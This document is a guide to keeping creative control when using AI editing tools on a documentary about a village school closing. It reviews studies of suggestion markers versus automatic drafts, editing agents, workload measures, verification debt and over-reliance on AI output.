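> This film is about the last year of a village school. The editor decides what it says and in what order. Correct spelling in the subtitles without asking, and list each correction. Point out factual errors, misleading cuts and anything a viewer could misunderstand, but don't fix them. Ask before changing the wording of the narration, the length of a clip or the order of scenes. If a request could mean two things, ask which is intended. Leave the silent ending at the gate as it is. Leave open whether the caretaker knew about the closure before the parents did. Keep interviewees' exact words, including their hesitations. In the narration, keep contractions, "perhaps" and "because". For each comment, give the timecode, quote the line and explain the problem. If you disagree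 with a choice, say so plainly, once, and give your reason. Say whether each point is visible or audible in the footage, an inference from it, or a guess. If you can't find evidence, say so.

The last instruction requires evidence instead of a percentage because the editor can check a timecode much more easily than the AI's claim to be 80% sure. The brief also lists the features that models tend to remove, since a general request to preserve the author's voice may not protect them.

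Individual requests need similar care:

| Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|
| "Improve this narration and make the ending stronger." | "Comment on the narration from 24:10 to 26:00. Find up to five places where a viewer might misunderstand who decided to close the school. Quote each line and explain the problem. Don't rewrite anything." |

Asking the AI to "improve" a text allows it to change anything, and asking for a "stronger" ending lets it decide what the ending should achieve. A more neutral verb wouldn't solve this, because van Nuenen found that "rewrite" changed style about as much as "improve" did. A better request specifies the passage, the problem and the form of the answer.

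The editor can test the brief on a page of narration that contains a wrong date, an unusual image and a deliberately open question. The AI should point out the date without correcting it. It may criticise the image, but it should leave both the image and the question unchanged. If it edits the page instead, the editor should revise the brief or try another model before using the real narration.

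## Working from AI suggestions rather than finished drafts

An AI that has searched the school footage can deliver a finished draft of the rough cut, with the clips already chosen, trimmed and joined, or it can suggest separate passages for the editor to accept or reject one by one. The editor can also build the rough cut without either kind of help.

When an AI puts clips in a finished draft of a film, they stay in unless the editor removes them, but if it only suggests the same clips, the editor has to add each one. Suggestions also let the editor judge one choice at a time, whereas an editor who dislikes a draft may struggle to tell whether the problem is the selection, order or pacing. However, the editor needs a draft to see how the clips work together.

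### How RankCut makes its suggestions

Shah, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *RankCut*, compared all three ways of working. Their system runs inside Premiere Pro and shortens recordings of people talking, such as interviews and meetings. The editor can set a target length and say what to focus on. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, then works through the transcript in three stages:

1. It summarises the transcript and describes what each speaker contributes.
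2. It turns the summary and the editor's instructions into selection rules. For a podcast about new headphones, the rules asked for the product launch, some usage figures, one tip and a brief mention of regulations.
3. It applies the rules to about 50 sentences at a time, ranking them and labelling each one green (include), yellow (review) or red (leave out).

The second stage matters most for creative control, because the rules determine what counts as important. If the rules for the school film specified "the reasons for the closure", the suggestions might leave out the caretaker. RankCut stores the rules as text that people can read and change before the ranking starts, so an editor can correct the whole set of suggestions at once.

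The system converts each sentence's rank into a score:

score = 1 − (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here *r* is the sentence's rank and *N* is the number of sentences in the group. The sixth of 51 sentences scores 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. RankCut displays this as a confidence score, but the score only compares a sentence with the others in its group. If the school's parents spent 50 sentences discussing the car park, the top-ranked one would still score 1. The model assigns the colours separately, so it could mark that sentence red.

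After removing near-repetitions, RankCut puts coloured markers on the editing timeline, each showing the passage's score and a short excerpt. The editor can accept, reject, trim or merge them. RankCut can also assemble a draft itself, filling the target length with green passages first, then yellow and then red. It always keeps the passages in their recorded order.

RankCut also works only from speech. It would put no marker on footage of the caretaker silently locking the gate, so an editor who reviews only markers would never reconsider that footage. Shah and colleagues warn that selecting from transcripts can also under-represent quieter or interrupted speakers, who in the school film might be the children.

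### A comparison with 11 editors

Shah and colleagues tested the system with 11 editors, ten of whom had at least six years of professional experience. Each editor made three 60-second cuts: one by hand, one with the automatic draft and one with markers. The source videos ran five to six minutes and covered topics such as travelling alone versus in a group, and each cut had to include the opposing views. Editors read the full transcript first and then had up to 15 minutes to edit. Both AI versions used the same ranking engine, so any difference should come mainly from how the system presented its choices.

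| Median rating, out of 5 | By hand | Automatic draft | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Quality | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3 | Not asked |
| Control | Not asked | 4 | 4 |
| Satisfaction | 3 | Not asked | Not asked |

Afterwards, the editors compared the three workflows directly, and some named two:

| Number of editors choosing each | By hand | Automatic draft | Markers | Two workflows |
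|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt fastest | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Best for a tight deadline | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Best starting cut | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Most control | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Most mentally demanding | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Editors rated markers highest for efficiency, even though most of them felt the automatic draft was faster. They may have counted the work of fixing a draft as well as the time to get one. One editor said of the automatic version, "It's fast, but I don't know why it chose that clip." The editors rated quality themselves, and no outside viewers judged the finished cuts.

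### Claims about trust and control

The paper's text reports higher median ratings for markers than for the automatic draft on both trust and control, but its table shows equal medians. The spread of the ratings gives some support to the claim about control, since the middle half ran from 4 to 5 for markers and from 3 to 4 for the automatic draft. The trust ratings differed only in being more varied for markers.

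The editors' ratings don't support the paper's conclusion that markers gave more trust, control and satisfaction than either alternative. Median trust was highest for manual editing. Editors didn't rate control for manual editing, or satisfaction for either AI version. When asked which workflow gave them the most control, six chose manual editing and two chose markers alone.

The results most likely mean that markers give editors more control than an automatic draft but less than working by hand. This interpretation is tentative because, with 11 participants, one or two different answers could change a median. Several of the researchers also work for Adobe, which makes Premiere Pro.

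The short videos are a bigger limitation. Someone who has just read the transcript of a six-minute discussion knows all the material and can easily notice a bad suggestion or a missing argument. The school editor has 40 hours of video, which would produce far more markers than anyone could check carefully. Suggestions might be more useful to the editor, because finding things takes longer, but the editor would be less likely to notice what the suggestions left out.

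### Two ways to use the same markers

One editor, P4, received 18 markers on a video, seven of them green. P4 built the cut around the green passages, added two yellow ones to connect them, and removed a redundant introduction, all in less than eight minutes. Most of the editors worked similarly, but P2 used markers on the same video in nearly the opposite way.

P2 received 22 markers but largely ignored them at first, not wanting "to be biased by colors". P2 assembled a story from memory and notes, then used the markers to look for omissions. P2 found and restored one passage, about the consequences of the dispute. P2 took about 13 minutes and reported feeling more ownership of the result.

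P2's experience fits the experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which people who wrote down their own ideas before using AI felt more ownership of them. But P2 may just care more about ownership, and comparing two people can't show that the order of work caused the difference.

The two methods also catch different mistakes. P2 could compare two independent selections and check the differences, which is how the missing passage turned up. P4 had no selection to compare with the AI's, so was less likely to notice anything the AI had wrongly left out. Neither method finds a moment that both the editor and the AI overlooked.

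P4 still exercised judgement by rejecting and adding passages. An editor who accepted every green marker without thinking could end up close to the automatic draft, because the same ranking produces the markers and the draft. Separate suggestions give the editor more opportunities to decide, but don't ensure that the editor uses them.

### What small suggestions cost writers

Research indicates that even small AI suggestions may make writing feel less like the writer's own. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, people writing letters felt in control because they could choose when to ask for help and reject or edit the suggestions. But those who accepted too many found their letters less personal.

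*Who Owns the Text?* measured writers' psychological ownership of text written with an AI editor that offered short suggestions to accept one by one. Ownership was about one point lower on a seven-point scale than when people wrote unaided. Presenting the suggestions as coaching from a named persona reduced the loss only slightly, to 0.85 points.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which suggested paragraphs reduced writers' sense of ownership more than suggested sentences did. Writers also felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text themselves than when the software inserted them.

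These results support giving help in small pieces, but film editors may react differently. Editors don't compose the caretaker's words, so accepting a suggestion doesn't take that work away from them as it does from a writer. Whether they feel the film is theirs may depend more on choosing and arranging those words.

### Suggestions before and after the rough cut

AI can also offer suggestions before anyone selects a clip. *ChunkyEdit* (Leake and Li, 2024) presents an early tool that groups interview clips by theme. Editors had told Leake and Li that they organise footage around central themes, which is slow to do by hand. With the tool, the editor moves the finished groups into an ordinary editing program to build the story. Leake and Li tried four ways of finding themes and evaluated the tool with eight professional editors. Grouping leaves the main storytelling decisions to the editor,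 although the choice of themes can influence those decisions. If the software files a parent's remark about the council under "money" instead of "trust", the editor may see the closure as a story about budgets.

After the rough cut, editors refine the timing of each cut, sometimes by a single frame. They might lengthen a pause, or show the listener's face before the speaker has finished. In *Micro-Edits*, Tran, Shin and colleagues (2026) developed a tool for this stage. For each cut, it estimates how far the picture can change before or after the sound without a visible lip-sync error. Within that range, it marks possible cutting points and gives an editorial reason for each, such as continuing a movement or cutting before a blink. It can also find reaction shots by character and emotion. The tool applies an edit only when the editor clicks.

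The researchers tested the tool in two studies with a total of 16 editors, who had one to 15 years of experience. Each editor refined one short dialogue scene with the tool and another without it. In the second study, the nine editors whose logs were complete made 1.4 changes a minute with the tool and 4.9 without it. But their sessions were slightly longer with the tool, averaging 13.1 minutes compared with 11.4.

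Tran and colleagues conclude that the editors used the effort they saved to try more alternatives. Seven of the nine applied a suggestion, watched the result, undid it and tried another. One editor found a shot of a character slumping in a chair, which gave the scene a new meaning and influenced its ending. The number of changes is only a rough measure of effort, since one click can replace several manual adjustments. No independent viewers compared the finished scenes, so it's unclear whether the extra exploration improved them.

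From these results, Tran and colleagues argue that creative tools should automate the search for options and leave the choice to people, which is a version of the split at retrieval. They also warn that a single "best" suggestion can make people fixate on it, and that people explore less when AI has filled in a whole structure, because changing it seems like a lot of work. The split works better for refining a cut than for searching raw footage, because the editor has only a few seconds of material to look at and can easily try a cutting point that the tool didn't mark.

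### Suggesting the next sequence

Some systems suggest several joined shots at once, which is more than a single clip but less than a full draft. Sandoval-Castañeda, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026) describe one called FilmGPT in *Autoregressive Modeling of Film with Applications in Video Montage*. They trained it on 6,200 hours of edited film to predict what comes next, including when a cut comes. Given raw footage, it looks for shots that would plausibly follow the sequence so far, tries different lengths for each, and adds the most likely one. It can use only existing footage.

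In one demonstration, an editor described what the next sequence should show, and FilmGPT offered candidates to choose from and modify. An amateur used it to turn 288 minutes of documentary footage into a 3.5-minute film in a few hours. The researchers consider the film acceptable and say such work often takes several days. The result is promising, but it comes from one person making one film, and the researchers ran no timed comparison and did not have viewers rate the film.

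The amateur used about one minute in every 82, almost the same proportion as the school film will use. But the school film will be more than eight times as long, and FilmGPT can process only about two and a half minutes of film at once, so it couldn't judge whether an ending fits the opening. Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues designed it for pacing and continuity and leave the story to the editor.

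A system that favours likely shots will probably also favour conventional ones, which may help an amateur but could work against an unusual choice. FilmGPT considers shots of up to ten seconds, so the school editor would have to extend the shot by hand to hold on the locked gate for 40 seconds. FilmGPT also makes continuity mistakes. In bakery footage, it cut from hands grabbing dough to hands placing visibly different dough in a tin.

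### Agents that assemble whole edits

AI agents can now turn raw footage into a finished video without help. In *Timeline-Bench*, Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026) gave 16 agents 56 real editing assignments, including documentaries and advertisements. One assignment was to make a 60-second film from about four hours of footage. 43 professional editors then compared the agents' videos with edits by people, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human edit in 83.5% of judgements and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no preference in the rest.

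The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra and written editing advice, completed 15 of the 56 assignments to the required standard. That standard included a quality score from AI judges calibrated against the editors' preferences. In nearly three quarters of the unsuccessful attempts, the agents followed the explicit instructions and delivered working files, but the videos weren't good enough. According to Gupta and colleagues, the agents looked at footage through still frames and transcripts, and checked their work for defects instead of craft.

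An earlier test, *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found the largest gap between agents and experts in turning long videos into short ones, where the best agent scored 30% and the experts 95%. Agents often used up their allotted effort transcribing or sampling the source and never started the edit. Those agents used older models such as GPT-5.5, and the scores aren't comparable with the Timeline-Bench results. Still, a 40-hour project would make this problem worse.

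In other tests, AI agents scored closer to people. *Auto-Director* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate agents plan the script, organise the footage, edit it and criticise the result. The system scored 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.62 for professional editors. But an AI model gave those scores from sampled frames, which show little about rhythm, and the researchers don't claim to have matched human editors. When Ding and colleagues asked people to rate film recaps, the AI-edited ones scored close to human-edited ones for watchability (3.94 compared with 4.28 out of 5) but far lower for professional editing (2.75 compared with 4.38). Viewers may therefore enjoy a draft that an editor would not want to release.

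Where an agent gets the story affects creative control. The survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) compares three systems. CutClaw fits its narrative to the music, DIRECT passes an intention from a screenwriting agent to an editing agent, and CineAgents builds an account of the story from the footage. The school editor could instead give an agent the written story plan. The agent would then have fewer narrative decisions to make, though it would still choose which moments represented each part.

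An agent's goal can also conflict with the purpose of the film. In *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity*, Nath, Ferres and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at the media company Bertelsmann that makes trailers for a television drama. The agent worked out its own 24-step workflow, and its trailers averaged over 100 clips. Bertelsmann's editors liked the results. The researchers note that trailers may deliberately distort a story to arouse curiosity, which is normal in drama. In a documentary trailer, the same technique could make a parent appear to support the closure. Nath and colleagues conclude that agents should support editors and leave them in control of the final output.

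### The case for a finished draft

The simplest argument for a draft is that it is quick and cheap. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, agents typically finished in 16 to 61 minutes, depending on the agent, and the best one cost an estimated $9.76 per video. If the draft is bad, the editor can throw it away and lose little except the time spent watching it. Repairing it can take more time, as SWR's editors found with their automatic news cuts.

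A draft may also be better than what the editor would have made, so an editor who refuses to look at drafts will miss some good ones. One of the editors who tested RankCut called the automatic cut "so good—it's better than what I cut", and several others said it could be better than their first manual attempt. These were one-minute summaries made under time pressure, which suit an automatic system. But professionals also preferred the agent's version to a finished human edit in about one in nine of the Timeline-Bench judgements.

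Finally, separate suggestions can't show everything a draft can. Three clips may each seem worth accepting but make the film drag when used together. An editor may also reject a quiet shot of the corridor when it is suggested alone, then see in a draft that it gives viewers time to absorb the previous scene.

The choice between suggestions and drafts depends partly on how much of the AI's work the editor can see. A draft that comes with an outline and an editable timeline is easier to question than a single video file. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Structures as Substrates for Human-AI Co-creation Environment*, gave ten video creators a system that lays out the material it generates as an outline, a grid of scenes and a timeline. The creators could edit the work in any of these views, and the evaluation found that they stayed aware of what the AI was doing and in control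 of it.

### Suggestions and drafts for the school film

The school editor should first compare the AI's selection rules with the story plan. If the plan follows the caretaker but the rules select official explanations, correcting the rules will save the editor from rejecting many suggestions later. The editor should also mark important silent moments by hand, because a system that works from transcripts won't suggest them.

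P2's method is better for scenes central to the story. The editor can assemble the scene from the viewing notes before turning on the AI's markers, then look at any green passages the scene leaves out. P4's method is good enough for more routine material, such as a short sequence of parents explaining the new bus route. With either method, the editor should watch each passage in context before accepting it.

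A full AI draft is most useful after the editor has finished a rough cut, because the editor then has a version of the film to compare it with and is less likely to adopt the AI's structure by default. The editor should ask for an editable timeline that keeps the original timecodes, so that they can trace each clip back to the footage.

The editor can then treat each difference between the two versions as a separate suggestion. Suppose the rough cut contains 90 clips and the AI's draft contains 85, with 50 in both. The editor watches the whole draft once to judge its rhythm, then goes through the 35 clips that only the AI chose, asking what each would add and what it would replace. If four of them improve the film, the editor can use those and discard the rest of the draft.

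## Keeping the checking of AI output manageable

Each AI suggestion for the school film may save the editor some work, but it also adds something to check. Checking 35 clips might take a morning, but checking thousands could take longer than watching the footage and leave the editor little attention for the story.

### From making to judging

An editor who works with AI spends less time finding and assembling material and more time writing requests and comparing and checking the results. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), which draws on more than 30 years of research into automation, describes this as a shift from producing output to evaluating it, often with little knowledge of the context. The tools can also produce more than people can evaluate properly.

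*Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information seeking with AI, lists the decisions this adds. People have to choose their questions, judge whether an answer is good enough and how far to rely on it, fit it into their work, and recognise when to stop. These demands are metacognitive, meaning that people have to monitor and direct their own thinking.

Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, argues that AI redistributes metacognitive effort instead of simply reducing it. When writers prompt an AI, they think about how to instruct it when they would otherwise be thinking about their narrative. They get plenty of practice at predicting what the AI will do and refining its output, but less at setting their own goals or asking whether someone else would have got much the same result. Mikeda bases this framework on other people's studies, mostly of writing and idea generation,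 and doesn't test it. If it is right, the school editor could spend a day improving an AI's sequence without asking whether the film needs it.

Whether cognitive load rises or falls depends partly on whether judging something is harder than making it. Recognising the caretaker in a clip takes less effort than finding the clip by hand. But working out why a sequence of 12 clips leaves out the children may be harder than building the sequence, because the editor has to reconstruct choices they didn't make.

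For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. Checking the AI's work became a strain when people had to rebuild enough understanding of it to answer for it. The interviews showed little opposition to AI itself, so that doesn't explain the strain.

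### What the NASA Task Load Index measures

Many studies measure cognitive load with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *Generative artificial intelligence and terminology work* uses the unweighted version, which averages the six ratings after reversing the one for performance. On a seven-point scale:

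load = (mental + physical + time + effort + frustration + (8 − performance)) / 6

Suppose the school editor checks a batch of clips and gives ratings of 5, 1, 4, 5 and 3, and 6 for performance, which counts as 2. The load is (5 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 3.3. If the editor had accepted every clip without watching it, mental demand and effort might both have been rated 1, and the load would have been 2.0. A lower score can therefore mean the tool helped or the person stopped checking.

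The score also can't separate different kinds of mental work. In the terminology study, a single question about mental demand covered writing prompts, understanding the output and making professional judgements, so an editor with a high score wouldn't know which of these to change.

*Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* reports that well-designed self-ratings of effort tend to agree with performance and physiological measures. But people differ in how demanding they find the same task, and they may misreport their effort. Comparing two ways of working is therefore more reliable when the same people try both.

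### Experiments with creative tools

In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) built a photo editor in which a user can type an intention such as "make the leaves pop". An AI model then chooses up to six controls and sets their starting values, which the user can adjust. The researchers compared this editor with a version in which users chose and set the controls by hand. Both versions had AI tools for selecting objects and filling in parts of the picture.

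Twelve practitioners took part in the study, published in October 2026. Six described themselves as intermediate and six as professional. Each edited one photograph with each version.

| Average result | Controls set by hand | Controls composed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, six intermediate users (out of 7) | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Mental demand, six professionals (out of 7) | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| Mental demand, all 12 (out of 7) | 3.42 | 2.67 |
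| Felt in control, all 12 (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.25 |
| Changes made by the user per minute | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Time taken, in minutes | 16.8 | 16.6 |

Intermediate users may have gained more because they had more trouble finding the right controls. One said that users "just don't have to search through 400 sliders". Professionals would save less effort because they already know which slider they want but still have to assess the AI's choice.

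However, the difference between the groups is exploratory. Across all 12 users, none of the six NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between the two versions. The change in mental demand did differ between the groups (*p* = 0.027), but Amin and colleagues compared the groups on 13 workload and creativity measures without adjusting for the number of tests. With 13 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The professionals' ratings also started near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall.

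Users spent about as long on the photographs with either version, so they seem to have used the AI's help to try more adjustments. Eleven of the 12 preferred the AI version, although on average they felt less in control with it. One professional who became absorbed in the suggestions said he used his brain "a little less". A low rating for mental demand doesn't show whether thinking less made the picture better or worse.

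Larger studies of creative work give mixed results. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people rated their load about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale when they could request single-sentence AI suggestions. They also made fewer edits, but took about as long. However, they wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text.

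In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 students to sketch a laboratory building, then revise it using either AI-generated images or a website of real buildings. Changes in workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. The study compared AI with another source of ideas, so it doesn't show whether using AI is easier than working alone.

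Xiao and colleagues also review earlier studies. In some, people reported lower load with AI, while studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain found similar or higher load during demanding tasks. Seven of the 11 editors who tested RankCut said manual editing was the most demanding workflow, but they were cutting videos of only five or six minutes. None of these studies followed an editor through weeks of checking.

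### The "brain fry" survey

Surveys of workers can cover longer periods than these experiments. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues), published in March 2026, reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI "beyond one's cognitive capacity". One finance director said that after a long session with AI, they "couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense". For an editor, losing that judgement would matter more than the tiredness.

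According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers whose jobs involved little. ITPro describes oversight as directly supervising AI agents, while Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, gives reading and interpreting generated text as an example. Rogelberg's example is closer to what the school editor would do.

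This is a correlational survey by a consultancy, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired. To answer the question about brain fry, people also had to identify the cause of their own fatigue, and they could answer "yes" after a single bad afternoon.

The survey also isn't specific to creative work. Marketing is probably the closest of the jobs covered, and Search Engine Journal's *Marketers report highest rates of AI brain fry, report finds* puts the rate among marketers at 25%. But marketers also use AI for analytics and advertising platforms, so this figure is weak evidence about film editors. Axios adds that using AI to replace routine tasks can reduce the fatigue, which fits the idea that the kind of work matters more than the amount of AI.

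### When unchecked work becomes a problem

Checking every AI suggestion immediately would be exhausting and often pointless, because an editor never uses most of them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) offers a way to decide what can wait. Verification debt is the checking people still have to do before they can rely on something. It arises only when they build on an AI contribution they haven't checked.

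Suppose the caretaker says in an interview that "we all knew by March", referring to a broken boiler, and an AI labels the clip as being about the closure. The mistake does no harm while the clip is unused. But if the editor places the clip before the parents' meeting, writes narration about the caretaker's silence and adds a shot of a worried teacher, discovering the mistake later means reconsidering all three choices. Checking the label before using the clip would have taken perhaps a minute.

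Celik and Al-Hashimi attribute the debt to AI generating material faster than people can evaluate it, and to evaluation that may take more attention or expertise than people have. An output's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check, since one short claim can take days to investigate while a long summary of familiar material may be easy.

They propose setting "decision gates", points where somebody must either check the contributions that the next stage depends on or explicitly accept the risk. Between gates, people can explore freely as long as they can see what remains unchecked. For the school film, one gate could come before a scene enters the rough cut and another before release.

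Celik and Al-Hashimi's commentary is about scientific research and doesn't test the method. It also proposes a map that links every claim to its sources and assumptions, which AI agents would help maintain. People would have to check the map too, which could recreate the problem. A coloured label for unchecked clips would give a film editor much of the benefit with less upkeep.

### Checking 40 hours of suggestions

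RankCut provides figures for estimating how much checking a long project might need. In the test by Shah and colleagues, the editors P4 and P2 received 18 and 22 markers on the same video, which ran five to six minutes. An average of 20 markers in 5.5 minutes is about 3.6 a minute. At that density, the school footage would yield:

40 × 60 × 20 / 5.5 ≈ 8,700 markers

If the editor spent ten seconds on each marker, checking them all would take about 24 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from two sets of markers on one video, and the ten-second figure is invented. The rate in one set, 18 markers in six minutes, gives 20 hours, and the rate in the other, 22 in five minutes, gives 29.

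The school footage could also produce quite different numbers. RankCut works from speech, so an hour of children playing might yield very few markers. But by default it removes near-repetitions only when they occur within 30 seconds of each other, so if three parents made the same point in separate interviews, the editor would have to check all three.

Ten seconds is enough to read an excerpt, but not to watch the footage around it. If each check took more than about 16.5 seconds, checking all 8,700 markers would take longer than watching all 40 hours of footage. At 30 seconds each, it would take about 73 hours.

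The editor can reduce the number of markers, but each method hides something. Of the 40 markers in the two RankCut examples, 15 were green, 13 yellow and 12 red. These estimates use the same proportions, and also assume that one theme contains 15% of the markers and that the editor's viewing notes pick out five hours of footage:

| What the editor checks | Markers | Time at ten seconds each | What the editor may miss |
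|---|---|---|---|
| All markers | 8,700 | 24 hours | Silent moments |
| Green and yellow | 6,100 | 17 hours | Useful passages marked red |
| Green only | 3,300 | 9 hours | Passages that connect or explain the green ones |
| Green, one theme | 490 | 1.4 hours | Passages that belong to another theme or to none |
| All colours, five hours from the viewing notes | 1,100 | 3 hours | Moments the editor overlooked while viewing |

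P4 asked for a way to demote all the yellow markers at once "to hit time", but had needed two yellow passages to give the green ones context. Raising the threshold would have hidden both yellow passages. Similarly, in the school film, a father's angry remark might be marked green and the question that provoked it yellow.

Filtering by theme hides anything that fits none of the chosen themes. If the editor looks only at "closure" and "community", they may never see a child's story about the school cat, which might have made a better opening than anything under either heading.

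An editor can roughly estimate how much useful material a filter removes by checking a random sample of what it hides. If the editor keeps only green markers, the filter hides about 5,450 others. Checking 100 of these at random would take 17 minutes. If four were useful, the estimate for the hidden group would be about 220 useful markers, with a 95% interval of roughly 85 to 540. The editor could then lower the threshold for important scenes instead of checking everything.

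For a film whose editor watches all the footage anyway, the viewing notes are probably the best filter. They leave the first selection to the editor and cut the checking to about three hours. The editor can still search outside those five hours when a scene lacks something.

### Working rules for the school film

Asking for fewer alternatives reduces the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair takes three comparisons for three openings and 45 for ten. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment in which people from creative industries preferred an interface built around choices because it gave them more control. People from other fields preferred ordinary prompting, which was less demanding and required fewer choices. Three openings would be a reasonable starting point for the school editor, who could ask for more if none works. Shah and colleagues suggest that future tools could similarly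 show the next-best passages only after an editor rejects one.

Checking in batches limits interruptions. Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who followed a 200-person technology firm for eight months, recommend keeping AI work to a set part of the day and stepping back before a difficult decision. The editor could check names and dates in one session and quotations in another, so that each needs only one kind of attention, and should wait until the next morning to choose the ending. This advice comes from office work. Checks that the next scene depends on shouldn't wait for a batch.

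The amount of checking should also depend on the cost of a mistake. Judged by time alone, a check is worthwhile when:

checking time < chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × time lost to an error

The figures in these two cases are invented, except for the share of errors caught in the second. Suppose 5% of the labels on corridor shots are wrong, a quick look catches 90% of the errors, and each error wastes two minutes. Each check therefore saves an expected 0.05 × 0.9 × 120 = 5.4 seconds, so a ten-second check isn't worthwhile until the editor wants to use the shot.

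A misleading quotation may be rarer but take far longer to correct. Suppose 2% of the selected quotations mislead, and correcting one after the film is finished takes three eight-hour days. If a five-minute check of each quotation catches half of the misleading ones, the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,440 = 14.4 minutes per quotation, which easily justifies the check. The formula doesn't include the harm to the person misquoted, which is a further reason to check.

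Assuming that checkers catch only half the errors isn't especially pessimistic. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 398 people judged AI-generated passages about the four-day working week, working at their own pace with short summaries of the sources available. They recognised only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages as flawed (49%). Film quotations may be easier to check than arguments, but this result is a good reason to have a second person check the most damaging ones.

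Making each check easier also helps. Creators interviewed for *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) expected to be held responsible for inaccuracies even when AI had done much of the work. The paper calls for quick verification and clear sources. For the school film, this means rejecting any AI suggestion without a timecode, because the editor would have to find the passage before checking it.

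Finally, the editor should separate judging from prompting. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that users of ordinary prompting mainly struggled to find words that the model would interpret as intended, which often led to trial and error. An editor doing this can easily focus on whether the latest version follows the prompt better than the last one and forget to ask whether it suits the film.

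The editor could allow two rounds of prompting for each sequence, then close the prompt window, watch the result and compare it with the story plan. If the sequence still doesn't work, the editor can build it by hand or leave it out. No experiment has tested this exact routine, but it gives the editor a point to stop refining the AI's answer and decide what the scene is for.

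## Recognising and reducing over-reliance

An editor who has time to check the AI's suggestions may still accept some they should reject, and the number they accept doesn't show whether this has happened. If the school editor accepts 18 of 20 suggested clips, the AI may have made 18 good suggestions, or the editor may have stopped checking them properly. If the editor accepts only five, they may have chosen well, or they may have rejected better clips than the ones they kept.

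Reliance is justified when the output would pass a careful check. An editor who checks a large sample of transcribed names, finds no mistakes and trusts the rest is probably relying on the AI sensibly. Under-reliance means rejecting output that would have passed. To tell justified reliance from over-reliance or under-reliance, somebody has to judge the quality of the suggestions separately from whether the editor accepted them.

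### Three routes to over-reliance

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first version seen, can lead to over-reliance. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on AI use, cites an experiment in which people who saw AI-generated frameworks produced a narrower range of ideas, even after they stopped using the AI. If the AI's first opening for the school film shows the last school dinner, the editor may spend an hour choosing between shots of the dinner without asking whether the film should start there.

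People can also mistake fluent output for good output. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a professional television journalist who filmed an AI-written line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The line was grammatical and sounded confident, and the journalist was new to making short social media videos, so it was easy to trust the AI's wording over their own judgement.

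Lastly, AI help can come to feel like one's own thinking. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people overestimate how much they shape the goals of their conversations with AI. In another study it cites, people developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they were worse at remembering where each idea had come from, especially when they had mixed their own work with the AI's.

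Other evidence suggests the opposite. Mikeda cites an experiment in which people claimed 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had generated with ChatGPT, compared with 64% in a control group. People may know at the time that an idea isn't entirely theirs but forget later. By week four, the school editor could be defending the AI's opening as their own view.

### When AI works from a writer's own highlights

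In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalising an AI gives people more control by basing its output on what they consider important. The 46 participants each read two articles with opposing views, highlighted whatever they wanted, and then wrote an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words. While writing, they could ask GPT-4.1 for suggestions and insert them into the essay. For 22 participants, the AI drew on both full articles; for the other 24, it drew only on the passages they had highlighted. Participants knew which applied to them.

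The researchers calculated reliance from the final essay:

reliance = AI words left unchanged / all words in the essay

A 400-word essay containing 300 unchanged AI words would score 0.75.

| Average result | AI used the full articles | AI used the writer's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.710 | 0.924 |
| Share of AI passages accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Number of edits | 1,847 | 588 |
| Words in the essay | 515 | 415 |
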